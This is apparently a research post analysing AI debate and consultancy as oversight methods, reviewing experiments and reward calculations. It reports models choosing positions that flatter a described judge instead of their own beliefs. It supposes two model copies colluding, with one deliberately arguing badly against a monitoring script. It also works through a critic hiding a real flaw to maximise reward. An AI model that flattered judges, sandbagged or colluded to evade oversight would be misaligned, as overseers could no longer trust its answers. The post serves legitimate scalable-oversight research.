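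Another commenter, who had worked on the earlier consultancy and debate experiments, pointed out that debate training also lets a model choose its answer. The reward for winning affects which answer the model gives, so a debate-trained model would learn to give the answer it expects to defend successfully. It would then debate that answer against the next most likely winner, and it could do its calculations before committing to an answer. On this view, the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate. Roger agreed that he hadn't considered debate as a source of training rewards.

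He had already suggested something similar, which he called distilled debate. An expert predicts which side would win a debate, and the developer uses the prediction as the answer without holding the debate. This keeps the comparison of opposing arguments and averages out the judge's noise, but there is no transcript to check.

Letting the expert choose also gives the judge strong evidence about which answer is right, namely the choice itself. A judge that learns the expert usually picks the right side may give every justification full marks, and the reward will then no longer depend on what the expert picks. Roger's solution is for the judge to score each justification as if a coin toss had decided the side. To teach a judge to do this, the developer would train it on questions with known answers, using justifications that an expert wrote for randomly assigned sides. But if the expert argues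 worse for answers it disbelieves, the judge will learn to recognise reluctance, which an expert that has chosen its own side may not show even when it is wrong.

### What the open debate results measured

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the consultant and both debaters. The model's preferred answer was right on 88% of questions about an article the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions with no hidden article, and 71% of questions that combined text and images.

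In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by the consultant's wrong choices as by its right ones. In open debate, they noticed far more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Even so, open debate wasn't more accurate overall. Open consultancy was more accurate on questions about a hidden article. On the other questions, the two protocols were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and open consultancy was more accurate with weaker ones.

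A protocol can be less accurate and still be better for training. In a hypothetical example, the model is right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge accepts its answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepts right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judge accuracy | 77% | 75% |
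| Share of the model's mistakes that the judge catches | 10% | 50% |
| How much more often right answers win than wrong ones | 0 points | 30 points |

Training on the consultancy verdicts would not teach the model which answers are right, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward. Training on the debate verdicts would teach it something about this, even though the judge is less accurate overall in debate than in consultancy.

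However, every model in this experiment argued the side its prompt assigned rather than choosing one. Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts from their assigned-side experiments. They asked the model each question directly, then labelled the debater whose assigned answer matched the reply as the "protagonist", the one treated as having chosen its answer. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the model's direct reply.

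This was a sensible way to save about half the work, but as a result the study can't show whether a model argues better for an answer it has chosen, or whether an opponent behaves differently when it knows the other debater chose freely. An opponent that knows this has more reason to concede, because a capable model's free choice is evidence about which answer is right.

The relabelling also makes every assigned debate an "open" one, because in any debate between two copies of a model, exactly one copy argues for the answer the model would have given. Overall judge accuracy should therefore be the same in assigned and open debates.

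The experiment is still useful because it split assigned debates by whether the model's own answer was right, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show. Judges did better when the model was right. This could be because debaters argued less well for answers they disbelieved, but it could also be because the model's mistakes fell on harder questions or because the judge tended to make the same mistakes.

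### Consultants who are usually right

A consultant that chooses its side is much harder for debate to beat than one assigned a side at random. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a consultant with a randomly assigned side. They asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge specific claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o acted as the consultant and as both debaters. Debate raised judge accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0%.

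People ended up with the right answer in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for it and 37% of those where the consultant argued against it. Suppose the consultants had chosen their own answers, been right 90% of the time and been just as persuasive. Accuracy in consultancy would then have been about

0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 79%,

which is nine points better than debate. A judge who simply agreed with every such consultant would have scored 90%. The people in the study would have fallen short of that because they rejected the right answer in about 16% of the sessions where the consultant argued for it.

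Debate might help even when nobody is lying. People may distrust a lone adviser who is right, especially on a subject where they already have strong views, and hearing the other side fail to answer may reassure them. A developer wouldn't need debate for this if it could simply trust the adviser, but it can't do that on questions where nobody knows how often the adviser is right.

Letting debaters choose their side can also remove a clue that judges were using. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judging GPT-4 consultants were right 87% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants showed the opposite pattern, and the dishonest ones fooled judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily, or accidentally made such a good case for the right answer, that judges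 could tell it was arguing for the wrong one.

Suppose GPT-4 had chosen its own answer and been right 90% of the time. When it was wrong, it would have been sincere, and judges might have believed it as often as they believed its correct answers. Accuracy would then have been

0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 26% ≈ 69%,

compared with the 80% that judges achieved when the sides were random. The consultant would never have had to lie, and the judges would have been wrong more often. The 80% depended on the experimenters making GPT-4 lie, though, so it was never a good guide to how judges would cope with an adviser that believed what it was saying.

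### Choosing the side the judge will like

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues let models choose their positions in debates on moral and other questions with no agreed answer. They told each model that the goal was to convince the judge and win, then asked which of two positions it wanted to defend. In one version, the model also read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with its own view, such as a vindictive supporter of vigilante justice.

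All four models chose to argue against their beliefs much more often when they were given a description of the judge, in both debate and consultancy. They rarely did so without one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash argued against their beliefs more often as consultants, while o3 and GPT-4o did so more often as debaters. Facing an opponent therefore had no consistent effect across the models on whether they argued for what they believed.

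The models did what Roger's training scheme would reward. Defending vigilante justice is likely to earn an expert a higher score from a judge who admires vigilantes, whatever the expert believes. Open consultancy therefore encourages an expert to side with a judge's known prejudices. These models switched after reading one description of the judge in a prompt. A model trained against the same judge on thousands of questions could learn the judge's prejudices without a description.

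This also makes a chosen answer poor evidence of belief. Kenton and colleagues asked their model the question without saying what the answer was for, so it had no particular reason to think about a judge, while Carro and colleagues told their models that they had to win. Their results suggest that a developer who wants to know what a model believes should ask before mentioning a judge or a debate.

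Choosing a side didn't seem to make models good at defending it. In the consultancy sessions, models won more often with positions they believed than with positions they disbelieved, whether they had chosen the position or the experimenters had assigned it. A model that adopted a view to please the judge still did worse with it than with its own view. But Haiku judged these sessions without playing the character in the description, so the models may have argued their adopted views well for that character.

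Weak advocacy will be harder to spot if it persists when debaters choose their own answer. In an assigned debate, everyone knows that a debater may not believe the answer it defends. When a model has chosen its answer, a judge will naturally assume that it is sincere, and may conclude that its argument is weak because the evidence is weak.

### The debater that doesn't get to choose

Even if the first debater in an open debate chooses the answer it believes, its opponent must defend the remaining one. When the two debaters are copies of one model, the opponent will nearly always disbelieve that answer. One debater in each debate therefore still argues against its beliefs, as when answers are assigned, and any gap in effort between the two remains.

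A half-hearted opponent does no harm to the verdict when the first debater is right. The judge most needs a determined opponent when the first debater is wrong, but in those cases the opponent is defending a true answer it doesn't believe. Letting debaters choose their answer also doesn't stop a model from holding back on purpose. If both copies want the company to install the monitoring script, the first can choose to defend installing it and the second can argue badly against it.

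Forcing the second debater to disagree also has a drawback when the first is right. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to elicit common misconceptions. In six of the debates, the question was ambiguous, and the debater defending the wrong answer had found a reading that supported it. A debater that was free to agree with its opponent might not have looked for such a reading.

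### Letting both debaters choose

Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal, and think this might further improve judge accuracy. Neither debater would then have to defend an answer it doesn't believe.

If two copies of one model chose their own answers, they would often agree and have nothing to debate. If the model gives the same answer to a question 95 times in 100, two copies will disagree on it about 10% of the time. If the split between two answers is 60 to 40, they will disagree 48% of the time. Debates would therefore happen mostly on questions where the model is unsure, and when it is confidently wrong, both debaters would usually give the judge the same wrong answer.

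The debaters also need a reason to respond to each other. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues tried having two models each propose a solution. They soon abandoned this because a debater judged only on the quality of its own answer gains nothing by engaging with its opponent's.

### A critic that may agree

In their main experiments, one model instead proposed a solution, and a critic reasoned about it before deciding whether to agree. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. This is more promising than having two copies answer independently, because checking a finished solution can reveal a mistake that a model would make if it started from scratch. A critic may therefore sincerely object to an answer it would have given itself.

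The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer explained its own solution without a critic. Debate improved macro-F1 in five of the eight combinations of task, debater and judge. With Gemini models on logic puzzles, for example, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.91. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting more right ones.

Judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic's opinion, though. For the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of that drop. But further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement, and the team suspects that judges often just endorsed what the critic said. Each judge also came from the same model family as the critic, so it may have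 shared the critic's blind spots.

Julian Michael, first author of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, objected that this was no longer adversarial debate but an elaborate way of grading answers. He thought research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both formats. Michael's objection seems right as a warning about the results, which come from critics that had no reward for misleading anyone and so are evidence about critics that honestly try to help.

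Training would change a critic's reasons for agreeing. Suppose a successful objection earns 1, a failed one costs 1, and agreement earns nothing. If the critic has a probability w of persuading the judge, an objection is worth

w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1,

so the critic should object whenever w is above one half. The formula doesn't include what the critic believes. If it could persuade a careless judge to reject a correct solution 60% of the time, it should object to that solution. If it had found a real flaw but the judge would understand the explanation only 30% of the time, it should agree and say nothing about the flaw.

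Letting debaters agree would therefore protect honest behaviour in training only when the judge can usually tell good objections from bad ones. It is still better than the rewards that trained earlier critics to object to everything.

Elasky and colleagues suggest a similar scheme. The proposer and critic would win or lose reward when they disagree and get nothing when they agree, except that both would lose reward for agreeing on a wrong answer. This penalty would discourage them from agreeing on a lie, which worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. But developers could apply it only to training questions with known answers, and would have to hope that the habit carried over to other questions.

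### An opponent from another model

Using a different model as the opponent is the most direct way to get sincere disagreement. It helps less when the two models often make the same mistakes.

Suppose model A is wrong on 100 of 1,000 two-choice questions. Model B is wrong on 150, including 50 that A also gets wrong. Suppose also that two copies of A always give the same answer and don't change it.

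| A's opponent | Questions debated | A's mistakes that the opponent argues against | A's mistakes that the opponent believes are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of A, told to disagree | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Another copy of A, free to choose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, told to disagree | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| B, free to choose | 150 | 50 | 50 |

When B is free to choose its answer, both models argue for what they believe in each of the 150 debates. The judge also hears sincere objections to half of A's mistakes, compared with none when the opponent is a copy of A.

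When debaters choose their own answers, a difference in ability could skew the result instead of a difference in effort. In the sequential debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 76% of the time. If o3 were wrong and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right, o3 might well win anyway. Experimenters usually deal with unequal skill by having the debaters swap sides, but here a swap would make both argue against their beliefs. A developer would need two models of about the same ability that make different mistakes, and the strongest model available may not have an equal.

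Little evidence exists on how much leading models' mistakes differ in debates. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested pairing models from different families. The team planned to try this and thought models from the same family probably share blind spots. Carro and colleagues found related evidence in 2026, when they had panels of similar judges deliberate. A minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Judges who discuss a verdict aren't debaters, but the finding suggests that disagreement among very similar models may end too soon to be useful.

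If A and B both choose their own answers, neither will object to the 50 mistakes they share, so someone has to assign a model to argue against those answers. One option is to let B choose first and, whenever it agrees with A, give it the opposite answer and tell the judge that the side was assigned. The judge would then know which of B's objections were sincere, but on the shared mistakes the verdict would still depend on how well B could argue for an answer it thought was wrong.
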